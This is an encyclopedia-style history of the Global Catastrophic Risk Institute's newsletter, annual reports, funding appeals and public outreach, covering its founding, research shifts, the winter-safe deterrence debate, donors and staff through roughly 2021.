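# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's newsletter, annual reports and public outreach, 2011–2026

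## The founding of GCRI and a newsletter for a new field, 2011–2014

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a very small American think tank that studies nuclear war, artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics and other threats to human civilization. Risk analysts Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. In October 2012 it began an email newsletter, which it also reprinted on its blog. Most of what is known about GCRI's first years comes from those newsletters and blog posts, so the information here is the institute's own account unless the text names an outside source.

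### Global catastrophic risk and cross-risk work

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm human civilization worldwide, up to and including extinction. Baum told two analysts at the charity evaluator GiveWell that some definitions include events like the Second World War, which did great damage but had little effect on humanity's very long-term development (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*, 2013). GCRI uses the term more narrowly. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site where charities in this field post updates and appeals, that the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm.

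Most researchers study one such threat at a time. Cross-risk work studies several together, including how one affects another. An early GCRI paper by Baum, Tim Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra gives a clear example. In its scenario, governments cool a warming planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight, and then a war or a disease outbreak stops the spraying. Temperatures rise quickly, harming a population that the first disaster has already weakened. Baum (2013) called this "double catastrophe" possibly the worst case for climate change, and concluded that the outcome of geoengineering depends on other kinds of catastrophe, which an analyst who looked only at the climate would miss.

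Grant Wilson, a lawyer who became GCRI's deputy director in early 2013, traced a looser set of links in the September 2013 newsletter. Adding iron to the ocean feeds plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If that slowed climate change, it might also lower the risk of a pandemic, because a changing climate alters bird migration and so gives flu viruses new chances to mix. But adding iron might also tempt governments to skip emission cuts. Wilson wrote that such considerations were GCRI's reason for looking at all the risks together. His qualitative argument shows that the links exist but not how large they are.

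Baum told GiveWell that little research addressed strategic questions across risks, such as where to put resources. The notes from the conversation list only six organizations explicitly working across risks, including GCRI. Baum said that nobody yet knew whether more of this research would prove worthwhile, but that it was worth trying. He knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade or two. He and his colleagues had modeled one risk in detail, nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and their estimates of its probability in a single year still spanned several orders of magnitude.

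### From a conference to an institute

The founders, Baum and Barrett, met through the Society for Risk Analysis, the professional society for risk research. Baum and a colleague, Vanessa Schweizer, chaired two sessions on global catastrophic risk at its 2010 annual meeting, and Schweizer knew Barrett from a doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2012 post on GCRI's blog introducing Barrett, Baum recalled that both men wanted to build careers on the subject, compared many existing organizations and decided that the field had an unmet need. *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Baum's notice of Barrett's later move to a government post, gives the same account of GCRI's origin and dates its launch to 2011. According to GCRI's *October Newsletter* (2016), the institute had led symposiums at the society since 2010, the year before that launch.

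GCRI's original mission was to "help mobilize the world's intellectual and professional resources to meet humanity's gravest threats." GCRI later explained that in practice this meant leading a large community of people concerned with these risks while also doing original research. Because of this plan, which lasted until the institute changed direction in 2015, much of the content of the early newsletters concerned directories, dinners, discussion groups and introductions.

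By Baum's count, GCRI grew from three people to ten during 2012. They were affiliates more than employees. Tuncay Alparslan, who joined that autumn, was an assistant professor at American University, and Kaitlin Butler, who joined in November, was a research assistant at a climate consortium. In March 2015 Baum was still the only full-time staff member. GCRI also had some part-time paid help and a good deal of volunteer work, much of it by people whose regular jobs covered related research.

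*Meet The Team Tuesdays* (2012), GCRI's weekly series of introductions, suggests that the group recruited mainly through chance contacts. Maher found the group through web searches. Jianhua Xu, a risk researcher in Beijing, approached Baum after a conference session in Sydney. Wilson had just finished law school when he emailed Baum to ask for career advice.

### The first issues

GCRI's first newsletter was the *October 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It went out as GCRI launched a redesigned website with a new blog, and the website was the newsletter's lead item. The blog reprinted the main updates, so anyone could read them without subscribing.

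GCRI's third issue, the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), had eight items. The first announced a directory of 117 organizations working on some aspect of global catastrophic risk, with a short description of each. GCRI presented the directory as part of an effort to map the available talent.

GCRI's first two academic papers had been accepted for publication. Wilson's law journal article was about using treaties to limit the dangers of bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Baum's paper was about teaching astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, in a course on sustainability. Baum had also written about Hurricane Sandy for *Scientific American*'s blogs.

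The third item was an appeal to every reader to give at least a small donation to a crowdfunding campaign that Wilson and Baum had opened to extend the treaty research. Early in 2013, Baum reported on the blog that they had hoped to raise $8,000 and write a full journal article, but had raised $300 and written a short web article instead.

One item reported that Katherine Thompson, a psychology student at Columbia University, had given GCRI's first public lecture in November, over Skype, on how experience shapes people's sense of rare events. Listeners joined from across the United States, and one from Beijing. Another item covered the third and fourth meetings of a discussion group on nuclear war. The third meeting dealt with nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, and drew scholars from Stanford, Bristol, Johns Hopkins and the US Air Force's Air War College.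 The fourth covered "mirror imaging", the mistake of assuming that an adversary would act as the analyst would. GCRI was using this group as a trial run for other discussion groups.

The remaining items were short: an invitation to dinner in San Francisco during the risk society's meeting, a welcome to Butler, and a list of the month's staff interviews. Of the eight items, only the publications reported finished research. Most of the others were meant to bring people into contact with GCRI or each other.

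The blog versions of the 2012 issues have no covering letter. One appears in January 2013, addressed to "Dear friends" and signed by Baum. He explained that he had delayed the issue a few days to include two newly accepted papers. From then on, a signed letter usually came before the notices. Some letters covered only GCRI's own business, while others discussed the news, such as the H7N9 bird flu in April 2013 or American surveillance in July.

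Baum signed most of the letters, but other people usually posted them. The October 2012 issue is on Baum's author page on the GCRI blog, while the December and January issues are on Maher's, although Baum signed the January letter. The February 2013 issue announced that Maher was returning to Bard College to finish a degree. GCRI posted that issue a month late, with an editor's note saying it had forgotten to do so. The issues from February through October are on Wilson's author page. Wilson also wrote the September letter because Baum was away.

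### Directories, news and lectures

The organization directory was one of several free reference works. GCRI had already compiled a list of 36 blogs and 18 newsfeeds, and in December 2012 it added a guide to scheduling calls across time zones. Early in 2013 it published a directory of 66 conferences on six continents. The staff updated the directories, at least for a while, and *August 2013 Newsletter* (Baum, 2013) gives totals of 130 organizations and 71 conferences. GiveWell linked to the organization directory in its notes from that October.

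Robert de Neufville, who later became GCRI's director of communications, took on its news coverage. GCRI's *GCR News Summary March 2013* (2013) began a monthly digest of events across all the global catastrophic risks and invited readers to send in items. The digest ran on the blog, and the newsletter referred readers to it.

Lectures were the most ambitious of these efforts. The series had languished after Thompson's talk, but in June 2013 Baum announced six lectures over three months. He argued that online talks cost little, saved fuel, let people join from anywhere and could be arranged at short notice, whereas many conferences require submissions many months ahead. Audiences numbered around ten, which Baum considered good for networking and a chance to fix technical faults before trying anything bigger.

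Nine sessions took place between May and the end of August. Catherine Rhodes of the University of Manchester asked who owns the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. Itsuki Handoh of Kyoto spoke on phosphorus and chemical pollution. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student, discussed what social science could add to debates about artificial general intelligence, according to GCRI's *Miles Brundage Gives Online Lecture on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued for the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future in a talk that ran twice. GCRI's *Beckstead Reprise Lecture Scheduled For 28 August* (2013) attributed the repeat to popular demand.

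With ten people on a call, the series did little to mobilize professionals around the world, but it brought GCRI closer to a few collaborators. Dave Denkenberger, an engineer who lectured on feeding everyone after a catastrophe that blocks the sun, became a research associate within weeks. Handoh wrote a paper with Baum that appeared the following year.

The lectures stopped soon afterwards. In the last issue of 2013, Baum (2013) wrote that they would pause while GCRI shifted its effort to four cross-risk "synthesis" topics. The first was integrated assessment, which combines several fields to study, for instance, which catastrophes are most likely. The others were the interactions between risks, the choice of what to research first, and the actions that would reduce risk most, especially those that reduce several risks at once. He expected this work to help set priorities for everything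 else.

### A new fiscal sponsor

GCRI operated under a fiscal sponsor rather than registering as a charity itself. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that houses a project so that gifts to the project are tax-deductible. The arrangement suits groups too small to justify the cost of incorporating, but the sponsor's problems can affect them too. GCRI's first sponsor was Blue Marble Space, an organization interested in astrobiology, where Baum was also active. GCRI's *May 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported that Blue Marble Space had recently lost its tax-exempt charity status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.

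On 29 July 2013 GCRI moved to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a Los Angeles organization that sponsored about 100 projects. GCRI explained on its blog that the move legally separated it from Blue Marble Space, its previous sponsor. Baum told subscribers that SEE gave GCRI 501(c)(3) status for its fundraising, and that he still thought well of Blue Marble Space and would stay involved in it.

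Donors could now give to GCRI through SEE, a charity with the right tax status. If Blue Marble Space had not recovered its own status in the meantime, this ended a gap of roughly three months without such a charity. GCRI's donation page asks supporters to make checks out to the sponsor and write the institute's name on the memo line, and it describes these gifts as fully deductible under US law.

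### Fewer letters in 2014

The newsletter came out monthly for its first year. GCRI then combined the November and December 2013 issues into one, which it sent out about a week before the risk society's December meeting. It published five issues in 2014.

| Year | Issues | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | October, November, December |
| 2013 | 11 | Monthly from January to October, then November–December |
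| 2014 | 5 | January–February, March–April, May, Summer, November |

The newsletter also gave more space to other people's work. *January-February 2014 Newsletter* (Baum, 2014) listed twelve events for the year, from Davos to Berlin, and Baum was due to speak at four of them. The issue announced a project for the US Department of Homeland Security on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. In March–April Baum called for papers for a special issue of the journal *Futures*, and in May he reported on two talks at the United Nations about nuclear war.

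GCRI's *Summer Newsletter* (2014) went furthest in this direction. Baum summarized one research article and two reviews from GCRI, then eight publications from elsewhere, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a study of the climate after a war between India and Pakistan, and a proposal for underground refuges. He warned readers that the list was incomplete because too much was going on in the field, which had been less active two years earlier. The November letter described visits to research groups in Cambridge, Oxford and Boston.

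Between newsletters, GCRI kept publishing de Neufville's news digests almost monthly, with one double issue. The digests continued past the newsletter's summer gap, up to *GCR News Summary October 2014* (2014). In March 2015 Baum was still inviting people to sign up for a "monthly email newsletter."

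## A turn to research and press outreach, 2015–2017

In February 2015, when GCRI was just over three years old, Baum told subscribers that it was changing direction. He called its community building successful, "but our research has simply gone farther," citing papers in leading journals, talks around the world and articles in the popular media (Baum, 2015, *February Newsletter*). GCRI would now concentrate on its own research, above all on finding the best ways to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Its new mission was to "develop the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats."

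GCRI's mission statement no longer included bringing people together, but in practice this was a change of emphasis. Baum did not list anything that GCRI would stop doing. The online lectures had already paused more than a year earlier, and he promised that de Neufville's news digests would continue. GCRI also kept adding affiliates. In the same issue, it welcomed Gary Ackerman, who studied terrorism and unconventional weapons at a national research consortium, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who worked on AI safety.

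The new flagship project was an integrated assessment, a single study of all the catastrophic risks that would compare ways of reducing them. Baum and Barrett introduced the plan in a handbook chapter, "The most extreme risks." Progress was slow, and in 2017 both men were still giving talks about the project, at a colloquium on catastrophic threats in the spring and at separate events in June. The resulting paper was well short of a finished comparison. GCRI described it as offering "a concept for and some initial work towards" an assessment.

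### The winter-safe deterrence dispute

Within weeks of the announcement, one of Baum's proposals for reducing risk started an argument. On 9 March 2015 he summarized his new paper in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity.

The danger of nuclear winter is a reason to cut nuclear arsenals deeply, but nuclear-armed countries want to keep their weapons, largely to deter attacks. In the paper, Baum asked whether other military forces could deter attacks instead. He defined "winter-safe deterrence" as military force that would meet these countries' deterrence goals without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. GCRI's plain-language summary, *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, gives his proposed limit as 50 nuclear weapons worldwide, though further research on nuclear winter could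 change that number. Countries could keep small arsenals within that limit, or turn to conventional forces and several other kinds of weapon. Baum tentatively concluded that the idea was feasible.

One of the alternatives, Baum's suggestion that non-contagious biological weapons might have a role, drew most of the criticism. He made it in the month that the treaty banning biological weapons turned 40. Specialists in biological arms control objected on Twitter almost at once, and on 11 March Kathryn McLaughlin of the group Biosecu.re published a rebuttal. The *Bulletin* then hosted a roundtable, for which five specialists wrote nine essays and Baum wrote two replies. *New from the Biodefense Faculty* (2015), in the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report, pointed readers to the exchange.

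Some critics doubted that biological weapons would work as a deterrent. Furmanski (2015), a physician and medical historian, had several concerns about the column but addressed only this one in his essay, "Bringing a knife to a gunfight." He observed that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the later atmospheric tests had made the power of nuclear weapons obvious. Others defended the ban. Gigi Kwik Gronvall of the UPMC Center for Health Security titled her contribution "The biological weapons ban increases US security." Brett Edwards of the University of Bath, who had compiled the early reactions, wrote of the "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2015).

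GCRI told its subscribers about the dispute in June, two months after the roundtable ended, in its first newsletter since February. Baum wrote his letter about it, calling it "a little controversy we recently found ourselves in." He presented the paper as a search for safer options for deterrence.

Baum (2015) answered his critics most clearly in *Debate Page*, a page on his own website that also lists their articles. He conceded the main point of contention. He had thought that non-contagious biological weapons held some promise, but the debate had produced several reasons why they did not. He kept the rest of his argument. Ideally, he wrote, states would not feel any need to threaten each other with massive destruction, but as long as they do, someone should ask which weapons would be least bad. He also wished he had known about the treaty's anniversary, because he would have phrased things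 differently.

Baum also complained that the first reactions on social media were harsh, and he worried that such treatment would push researchers toward safer, less innovative ideas. He named an article by Tom Inglesby, the director of the UPMC center, as a model of polite disagreement. Inglesby had some reason to be annoyed, because Baum was at a workshop of the center's program for emerging biosecurity leaders when the dispute broke out, and some people mistook winter-safe deterrence for the center's own idea. In February, GCRI had announced Baum's place in the program as a chance to build ties between the biosecurity and catastrophic risk communities.

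Baum's concession removed the option that had drawn most of the criticism but left the limit of 50 nuclear weapons in place, since the roundtable had dealt mainly with biological weapons. *Contemporary Security Policy* then ran a symposium on the paper, with essays by three security scholars. In *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk*, Baum (2015) thanked them and said the discussion had helped refine the concept. The original paper later made a shortlist of five for the journal's annual best-article prize. In October 2016, Baum told the story of the dispute at a fear-themed night of the Story Collider, a live show of personal stories about science.

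### From monthly digests to quarterly reports

GCRI had started its news digests as a trial, expecting to publish them once or twice a month. Two years later they were a regular feature. The March 2015 issue opened with the framework agreement on Iran's nuclear program, and the June issue with Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment. GCRI's *News Summaries Added As Resource* announced that the digests now had their own page in the website's main menu. Baum also posted the July and August digests on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a larger organization that works on AI and other risks (Baum 2015, *GCRI News Summaries*).

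In September 2015 Baum announced three newly funded projects. The Global Challenges Foundation, a philanthropy in Stockholm, would pay for the first, a quarterly report on everything happening in the field. GCRI described it as an expanded version of its monthly digests, with some new features and more attention to work that reduces the risks. Baum and de Neufville had contributed to the foundation's report *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* earlier that year. The foundation also paid for the second project, a risk analysis of nuclear war. The third modeled risks from artificial intelligence.

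GCRI kept publishing its digests alongside the quarterly reports. The digests were still monthly in the spring of 2016. From that summer, each one covered two months, and Matthijs Maas wrote them instead of de Neufville.

### A productive year on a small budget

GCRI was still short of money after these grants. In the December 2015 newsletter, Baum asked readers for holiday donations and wrote that "GCRI's success is limited mainly by its available funding." In the rest of his letter, he returned to the theme of the new mission. He argued that the actions people can take to reduce a risk are what ultimately matter, and that if nobody can do anything about a risk, even a very large one, attention should go elsewhere.

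Two months later he reported what the first year of the new direction had produced. Baum, in *February Newsletter*, counted:

- nine peer-reviewed journal articles and two book chapters
- an edited collection of ten papers, five of them by GCRI affiliates and included in the total above
- 19 popular articles, some of them in the *Guardian* and the *Bulletin*
- ten talks in two symposia at the risk society's annual meeting
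- eight other speaking engagements, including at the United Nations

This is a lot of output for an institute with one full-time employee, though not all of it resulted from the change of direction. Baum had called for papers for the collection, a special issue of *Futures*, in early 2014. He did not report how many people read the popular articles or whether any official acted on the research.

He wrote that GCRI had done the work on a "shoestring budget" that was too small to sustain such productivity, and that most of its talent remained untapped. He planned to spend some time in the coming year building a larger funding base. A year later, in February 2017, he told newsletter readers that this effort had met with "only limited success." The institute had enough money to stay open but not enough to work at full capacity.

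### A director of communications

A donation from Pattern, an AI company, did change how GCRI dealt with the public. It paid for de Neufville's work as Director of Communications. GCRI's *August Newsletter* announced his appointment in 2016, saying he would run the website and the newsletter and lead a "renewed media outreach program." He also joined Baum, Barrett and Wilson on the leadership team. Baum noted that Pattern, like GCRI, had no central office, so its staff could live anywhere in the world.

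De Neufville began by looking for help. GCRI's *Volunteer/Intern Position* (2016) advertised an unpaid position of at least ten hours a month for three months. The intern would analyze media coverage of catastrophic risk and help plan how GCRI and its colleagues should approach journalists. GCRI (2016) also ran the advertisement on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk. De Neufville's *September Newsletter* carried a letter from Baum explaining that the aim was to improve coverage of the field, including GCRI, and to help someone start a career.

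GCRI took four interns instead of one. In November it introduced them as Marilyn Cotrich and Lena Wang, both undergraduates; Jenny Mith, a community manager; and Adam Scholl, a media entrepreneur and analyst. Baum called the applicant pool highly competitive but did not give its size.

In these months GCRI reported both its own writing for the press and coverage by others. Baum argued in the *Bulletin* that AI experts did not have to choose between near-term and long-term dangers, because some measures would help with both. After the November 2016 US election, he wrote there that the result made nuclear weapons risk more important. He also appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, to discuss how to get AI researchers who do not worry about superintelligence interested in safety.

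Coverage by general news outlets was lighter. *Fusion* interviewed Butler about online auctions of oil and gas leases, and *Wired* republished the article. She also spoke to the news site FiveThirtyEight for a column answering toddlers' questions. One child had asked why balloons pop, and GCRI reported that the article used the question to discuss catastrophic risks and mentioned the institute along with three others.

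### A more regular newsletter

The newsletter was appearing only rarely by the time de Neufville took it over. Only one issue came out in the first seven months of 2016.

| Year | Issues | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | January, February, June, September, December |
| 2016 | 6 | February, then monthly from August to December |
| 2017 | At least 10 | January, February, April to July, September to December |

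GCRI sent out six newsletter issues in the 19 months before his appointment and at least 15 in the 17 months from August 2016 to the end of 2017, almost returning to the monthly pace of 2013. The most likely explanation is that GCRI now had someone whose paid job included the newsletter, since Baum did not report any other large increase in GCRI's resources.

The newsletter's format also changed. In February 2015 Baum posted the issue himself, and his letter came before separate announcements, each with its own headline. A year later the issue consisted of his letter and links to two news digests. Under de Neufville, the notices were grouped by subject, with headings such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Nuclear War Risk." Baum still wrote and signed most of the letters, but the issues of October 2016 and January, April and July 2017 had none.

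When Baum did write, he often used the letter to argue a point. In May 2017 he wrote that GCRI was a think tank and not a campaign because a little well-designed research leads to better decisions about how to reduce the risks. In June he called the merits of the draft United Nations treaty to ban nuclear weapons ambiguous. The nuclear-armed countries would not sign, so the treaty could work only indirectly, by strengthening the norm against the weapons and adding to the pressure to disarm. The November letter presented a 99-page survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence, meant for people working on risk management and policy.

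The last issue of 2017 reviewed the year. Baum wrote in GCRI's December letter that the institute had made major contributions despite its limited budget. His first example was its largest set of symposia so far at the Society for Risk Analysis, which had accepted three full sessions. By his account, the society then encouraged GCRI to lead the creation of an official member group on global catastrophic risk. He also listed talks by GCRI affiliates at catastrophic risk events in Los Angeles and Gothenburg.

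## Annual reports, funding appeals and open calls for advisees, 2018–2022

GCRI reviewed 2017 in a single newsletter letter. At the end of 2018, Baum wrote a much fuller review that also appealed for money. It first appeared as "Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising" and is now GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the first in a yearly series. It covers the year's accomplishments, the plans for the next year and the funding GCRI wanted, and links to four longer posts with the details. The reports for 2019 to 2022 follow roughly the same order.

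### The case for growth

Baum wrote that GCRI "may now be at a turning point." He thought it had a good record but only enough money to do a fraction of what it could. He asked for $1.5 million, which would pay him, Barrett and de Neufville for three years and leave a modest sum for other hires. GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year.

Baum argued that GCRI should grow because it worked between academic research and practical decisions and knew about many risks at once. Because it had no central office, it could hire senior people who were unwilling to relocate. It was also cheap to run, since its fiscal sponsor charged only 6.5% for administration. Baum expected a larger GCRI to help other organizations too. While recruiting, it would meet people they might want to hire, and it could advise donors on where to give. Donors already asked for such advice, but GCRI had a conflict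 of interest as long as its own work was short of money.

In a separate post on its finances, GCRI said it had run on $100,000 to $150,000 a year for several years, using up its funds each year. Baum had often worked for well below the market rate, while Barrett and de Neufville spent most of their time on other jobs unrelated to catastrophic risk. Baum blamed the small budget on a "chicken-and-egg problem," in which an organization must already be large to attract large gifts. Government science programs preferred more likely and less speculative risks, and donors to the field nearly always funded work on one risk at a time. He also blamed himself, writing that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser."

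Baum quoted an outside analysis that had called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity." This supports his claim about cost, but productivity is a measure of output, and a donor would also want to know whether the work had reduced any risk. Baum's best candidate for work that had done so was GCRI's outreach to the United States Congress, its largest outreach effort of 2018. GCRI took part in many discussions with senior congressional staff about AI and national security, and helped other researchers join them. Baum thought officials were only starting to treat AI as a security issue, so early advice could shape policy for a long time. In a February newsletter, probably from the same year, he had described two invitation-only events in Washington. Barrett attended one on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, and Baum spoke at the other, a Federation of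 American Scientists workshop on strategic stability.

Baum wrote that the work in Congress had a "tangible impact," mainly by raising concern about the unintended harm AI could do. He named no office, bill or decision that had changed as a result, and outsiders can check little about private talks with staff. GCRI put more resources into this work. It told subscribers that in March 2019 it brought in Jared Brown, who had worked at the Congressional Research Service, as special advisor for government affairs.

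### What readers made of it

Baum summarized the case in *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, a short companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2018, GCRI had published six research papers and led the outreach to Congress with about one and a half full-time workers and around $140,000. Of the $1.5 million, it had already received $250,000, which would pay Baum and de Neufville to work on AI in 2019. Baum invited criticism in the comments or by email. The post received 11 points from readers' votes and no comments.

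A fuller public exchange followed in 2019, after Oliver Habryka reviewed GCRI's grant application for the Long-Term Future Fund and posted his doubts. The fund supports projects meant to improve humanity's distant future. As Baum understood the doubts, Habryka thought the research was of high intellectual quality but was not confident that it did enough good. Habryka believed that GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers, and was unsure the field understood its own strategy well enough to approach them yet.

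Baum replied that GCRI wrote for several audiences. Its paper on the probability of nuclear war addressed policymakers, partly because the sponsor had asked for that, while other papers were for risk analysts or AI researchers. He said that people who had not done policy outreach were usually more nervous about it than people who had. He also suggested that the fund send proposals on unfamiliar subjects to outside reviewers.

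Habryka also complained that he did not see GCRI making progress on the field's most basic questions. Baum listed three papers that he thought did so, and added that GCRI had always wanted to concentrate on such questions but had never received significant funding for them. Habryka answered that he found the broad overviews less valuable than some of GCRI's other papers. Baum defended one of the overviews by pointing to later work by larger organizations that also linked near-term and long-term concerns, but admitted that he did not know how much GCRI had influenced any of it.

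Baum answered a wider range of questions in *AMA Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, an "ask me anything" session on the Forum in December 2021. One reader asked for the three biggest problems slowing GCRI down. Baum answered that nobody yet knew the best ways to reduce the risks, that GCRI could not take all the necessary actions itself, and that it lacked capacity. He conceded that this was "perhaps a bit vague." Another reader doubted that research on AI ethics was worth doing before powerful AI existed, since people might make better decisions afterward. Baum replied that by then it could be too late, and that ethics also mattered for AI already in use, for instance by armed forces.

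### Plans and results

Baum had set out plans for 2019 on seven topics: the aftermath of a catastrophe, AI, cross-risk work, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, and strategy. He expected funding to decide which ones GCRI pursued, and it did. He wrote in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) that the money had come mainly for AI. GCRI had done some work on four of the other topics but none on nanotechnology or the aftermath of a catastrophe.

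Nanotechnology did not regain its earlier place, and GCRI listed no papers on it in its reports for 2019 to 2022. Baum had argued that it deserved attention because almost nobody was studying its long-term risks. GCRI explained that journals had so much trouble finding reviewers that one published his paper with Steven Umbrello after a single review instead of the usual two or three.

GCRI was founded to compare different catastrophic risks, and it continued this work without a large grant. In 2019 it published a study of using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Deflection would lower the risk of an impact, but a program to prepare for it might raise the risk of nuclear war. The study found that deflection could still reduce the total risk, even if nuclear war is a much bigger danger than asteroids.

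Baum had wanted GCRI's AI work to draw on research by Elinor Ostrom and others on how groups cooperate, and GCRI published a paper on collective action and AI in 2021. He had not expected AI ethics to become a significant focus, but by 2021 it had. All nine of that year's publications concerned AI, and three of them dealt with the ethics of nonhumans, the environment or sustainability.

GCRI also met only half of its plan for the leadership team. De Neufville became full-time in 2019, but Barrett did not. GCRI did pay Barrett in early 2021 to advise the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was writing a framework for managing AI risks. The work went well enough to attract more funding, which Barrett took up through posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

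The NIST project was typical of GCRI's later policy outreach, which moved from Congress toward bodies that write standards and plans. In 2019 GCRI joined discussions on the design of an international AI panel proposed by France and Canada. Baum and a colleague later sat on a working group at IEEE, the engineers' association, that was drafting a standard for how organizations govern AI. In 2021 GCRI interviewed experts about whether to discuss artificial general intelligence with governments, since a warning might prompt some governments to build it carelessly. It reached no conclusion that year and planned to try again in 2022, but again reported no result.

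| Year | Approximate annual budget | Reserves | Publications | Funding sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $140,000 | Used up each year | 6 | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | $250,000 | To early 2021 | 5 | Up to $1.5 million |
| 2020 | $300,000 | To early 2022 | 7 | No figure; cautious growth |
| 2021 | $400,000 | To early 2023 | 9 | No figure; expansion if possible |
| 2022 | $350,000 | To early 2024 | 9 | Enough to continue |

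The budget nearly tripled between 2018 and 2021, while the number of publications rose by half. That rise overstates the growth in research, because the 2018 figure counts only research papers and the later ones include essays, book reviews and blog posts. Baum attributed the low count in 2019 to papers still being in peer review, GCRI perhaps having become too cautious about quality, and de Neufville needing time to settle into full-time work. The extra money also went to things not counted as publications, such as advising newcomers and a reserve of about a year.

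Baum considered that reserve important. In December 2019 he commented on a yearly review of AI safety charities whose author doubted that the charities needed much more than 18 months of funding in reserve. Baum worried that such a limit would drive out senior people, who are more likely to have families and mortgages and can earn more elsewhere.

### Two main donors

Most of the new money came from two sources, one of which was Gordon Irlam, an individual donor. He gave the $250,000 that GCRI announced in late 2018 and another $250,000 a year later, both for work on AI. GCRI quoted him as saying he made the second gift because it mattered enormously whether anyone heeded the recommendations of researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He funded more AI projects in 2021.

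The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave GCRI $60,000 in 2019. GCRI later announced $209,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the same fund. Unlike Irlam's gifts, this money was for general support, so GCRI could spend it on any risk. The EA Forum's reference entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the fund's grants to GCRI at a total of nearly $450,000 by June 2022.

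Irlam's first two gifts and the fund's grants total about $950,000. GCRI's budgets for 2019 to 2022 add up to roughly $1.3 million, so it depended heavily on two donors. It also finished 2022 with reserves for another year, so it probably raised the $1.5 million it had asked for, but in smaller amounts over four years, which was too slow to pay for the full-time leadership team Baum had planned.

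### Five people

In January 2020 GCRI advertised for a junior research assistant and project manager. It hired McKenna Fitzgerald, who later led a new edition of the survey of artificial general intelligence projects. The pandemic that began that spring did GCRI little direct harm, since its staff already worked remotely, but Baum chose to expand the institute cautiously in case donations fell.

Andrea Owe, an environmental and space ethicist in Oslo, joined GCRI as a full-time research associate in February 2021. She had been an intern there in 2018 and a contractor in 2020. She argued that AI ethics paid too little attention to animals, ecosystems and other nonhumans, and cited phrases like "human-compatible AI" as examples. In GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), Baum attributed the hire to increased funding.

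With Owe, the core team had five members: Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Fitzgerald and Owe. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) dates this peak in team size to 2021–2022, but de Neufville left in December 2021, so the five worked together for less than a year. Fitzgerald then became deputy director.

Baum planned to let "the dust settle" before hiring anyone else. In GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), he described how Russia's invasion of Ukraine had drawn GCRI into public debate. GCRI used social media to publish analyses of the risk of nuclear war and discussed them with journalists. Baum had concluded that very few people in the field were explaining such events to the public, and he was inclined to have GCRI do more of it. By then he was no longer trying to expand the team, and Owe was about to leave.

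### The newsletter takes up public events

The newsletter had moved toward public events earlier. In 2018 and 2019, most of the letters introduced a new paper or an institutional change. Baum sometimes drew wider comparisons. In October 2018, he wrote that debates about AI risk resembled those about global warming because highly profitable industries drove both risks.

In 2020 Baum began writing about current events in his letters. In May he offered condolences to people who had lost relatives to COVID-19 and admitted that GCRI had no pandemic experts. In June he wrote about racism and the protests then under way in the United States, and summarized a formal statement in which GCRI argued that racism and global catastrophic risk were linked both morally and practically. In January 2021 he wrote about the attack on the US Capitol, which he called terrible in its own right. GCRI also tied the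 attack to catastrophic risk, because some extremists imagined a worldwide genocide of non-white people and because disinformation hampered efforts against climate change and the pandemic.

These letters were hard to reconcile with GCRI's description of itself as nonpartisan, as Baum knew. In the January letter he welcomed constructive work from people of all political views. GCRI also held private conversations that year about how groups in the field should handle partisan politics. It concluded that they should stay nonpartisan but could discuss such subjects with care.

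| Year | Issues | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | At least 8 | March to June, August, October to December |
| 2019 | 6 | February, March, May, July, September, November |
| 2020 | 8 | January, May to November |
| 2021, to June | 4 | January, February, May, June |

The February letter about the events in Washington would bring the number of newsletters in 2018 to nine. The newsletter became less frequent in 2019, when de Neufville, who had revived it, went full-time. Irlam's gift had paid for de Neufville to work on AI, and research probably took up much of his time. The longest run of monthly issues was from May to November 2020, in the first year of the pandemic.

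### An open call for advice

In 2019 GCRI returned to something like the community building of its early years, inviting anyone interested in catastrophic risk to get in touch for advice or joint work. GCRI described this first call as "preliminary" and "informal" and had no money to offer participants. The call grew into the yearly Advising and Collaboration Program.

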